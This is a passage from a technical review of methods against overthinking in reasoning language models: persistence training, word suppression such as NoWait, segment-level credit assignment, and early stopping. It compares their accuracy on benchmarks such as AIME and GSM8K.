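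*Know When to Stop* gives two similar examples from AIME 2025. A 4-billion-parameter model reached the correct answers, 279 and 237, then repeatedly confirmed them until it ran out of tokens. Getting the model to persist with unfinished ideas wouldn't have helped in either case, because it had already solved the problem.

The token budget can't explain every gain. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, Qwen3-8B averaged only 622 tokens before SteadyThought training, far below the budget. Its accuracy still rose from 79.7% to 83.3% with the training, and to 82.6% with NoWait instead. On GSM8K, where traces are also short, SteadyThought changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, but three of the four models already scored about 95% and had little room to improve.

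The switching penalty may be a better test of persistence than SteadyThought, since it hardly changed the average length in Peng and colleagues' comparison. It raised average accuracy by 0.05 to 1.75 points, which suggests that persistence itself improves accuracy slightly.

### Rewarding the useful part of a trace

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a model reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one, it penalises all of the reasoning, including the steps that led to the right answer. *Know When to Stop* addresses this with segment-level credit assignment. A program finds the answers a model states along the way, splits the trace at those points and compares each answer with the correct one.

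Suppose a model is asked how many even divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 18. The model first answers 12, then changes its answer to 18, confirms it, and finally goes back to 12.

| Part of the trace | Ordinary GRPO | Segment-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start to the first 12 | Penalty | Weak reward |
| From 12 to 18 | Same penalty | Full reward |
| From 18 to the second 18 | Same penalty | Smaller reward |
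| From 18 back to 12 | Same penalty | Penalty that grows with each token, up to three times its initial size |

A trace that contains the right answer but ends incorrectly gets a higher overall reward than a trace that never contains the right answer, but a lower one than a trace that ends correctly. Removing this partial reward lowered average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the untrained model's 55.7%.

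The training needs no labels other than the correct answer to each problem. To see how the reasoning changed, the researchers separately counted six signs of overthinking, which are not part of the reward: repeated passages, hedging ("wait, no"), abandoned approaches ("let me try another way"), contradictions ("can't be right"), recalculated numbers, and unusual length. Among traces of similar length, recalculated numbers separated wrong traces from correct ones most clearly. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recalculations per 100 words and correct ones had 4.9. Abandoned approaches were rare relative to length in both wrong and correct traces, so they helped much less to distinguish them.

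The best version combined segment-level credit with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's length bias. Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, it reduced the number of abandoned approaches by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, and raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. Average trace length stayed the same, so the accuracy gain is less likely to come from more traces fitting within the budget, although unusually long traces did become rarer.

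However, the gain was uneven. The score rose by 3.1 points on AIME 2024 but fell by 2.8 on AIME 2025, where the model lost correct answers most often and so should have benefited most. The method also reinforces successful corrections, so less abandonment is only one possible reason for the overall improvement.

A simpler reward for short correct answers did worse. Adding it to GRPO lowered the AIME 2024 score from 61.8% to 58.5%, and the models corrected fewer of their wrong intermediate answers.

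### Stopping earlier instead

Stopping the reasoning early is an easier remedy if the model already has the answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* compared the end of each trace with its best point. On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the best point, and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end than at the best point.

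The researchers then calculated ideal results for three ways of limiting reasoning, using the measured accuracies to make every choice. Full reasoning was 72.3% accurate.

| What the method chooses | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to reason fully or not at all on each question | 73% | 71.4% |
| A token limit for each question | 76% | 35.0% |
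| A stopping point for each trace | 81% | 14.2% |

Choosing a stopping point for each trace looks much better than the alternatives, but it also benefits most from chance, because it picks the point with the highest measured accuracy in every trace. The gap in accuracy between the best point and the end of the trace was 11.1 points with four sampled answers per cut, 9.9 with eight and 9.0 with sixteen. More samples would probably shrink it further, so the true ceiling on accuracy is likely to be below 81%.

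The researchers tested one published method of each type. None of the three had access to the correct answers, and all fell short of the corresponding ideal limit. ThinkBrake, for example, compares the log-probability of the marker that ends the thinking with that of the most likely other token at the end of each step, and stops when the difference is small enough. The burst-based exit rule discussed earlier was also limited, since it clearly helped only late in a trace.

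Nobody has compared an early exit with SteadyThought on the same models and budgets, but the two methods suit different failures. A well-timed exit would have prevented the failure in the trace about the three coefficients, because the model had found them long before it ran out of tokens. It would help much less with a trace that contains ten undeveloped proposals. A model can finish a short calculation while it writes its answer, but an exit can't supply a long argument that the trace never developed. Persistence methods are meant to make the model produce that argument.

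### When suppression removes useful changes

Suppressing too much branching can lower accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' tests, NoWait lowered the AIME 2024 score of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 5.4 points, that of Qwen3-8B by 6.3 and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by 11.2. NoWait made responses shorter, which should have helped it under the tight token budget, so the damage to the reasoning may be greater than these drops. Only Qwen3-32B kept its score, which agrees with the original NoWait results for large models. The smaller models' accuracy evidently depended on some of the checks and changes of approach that the banned words introduce.

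NoWait also lowered the accuracy of both image-reasoning models that Wang, Feng and colleagues tested, on all four image benchmarks. The largest loss was on EMMA-mini, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. A model may need to look at a picture again to notice a misreading, and banning "wait" and "check" makes it less likely to look again.

In *SmartSwitch*, interrupting the smallest model each time it switched ideas, up to the limit of three interruptions, lowered its AIME 2025 score slightly, from 20.0% to 18.9%. Sending the model back to an idea regardless of the idea's quality therefore did not help.

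Accuracy can drop for reasons other than the loss of useful switches. SEAL reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 79.9% to 24.8%, which is close to guessing, although it shortened responses by only 9%. NoWait shortened them by 31% and reduced accuracy by only 1.9 points. SEAL's steering vector probably disrupted the model's reasoning or its answers more broadly.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether SteadyThought makes models persist with wrong ideas. They collected problems on which another language model had judged a model's first thought wrong, and had the model continue from that thought before and after training. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the correct answer in 13.2% of cases before training and 20.3% after. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 23.5% to 26.6%. Both used about 30% fewer tokens after training. The untrained models may have reached the token limit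 more often here too, but training to persist did not stop either model from abandoning a wrong idea. Both trained models still failed on more than 70% of these problems.
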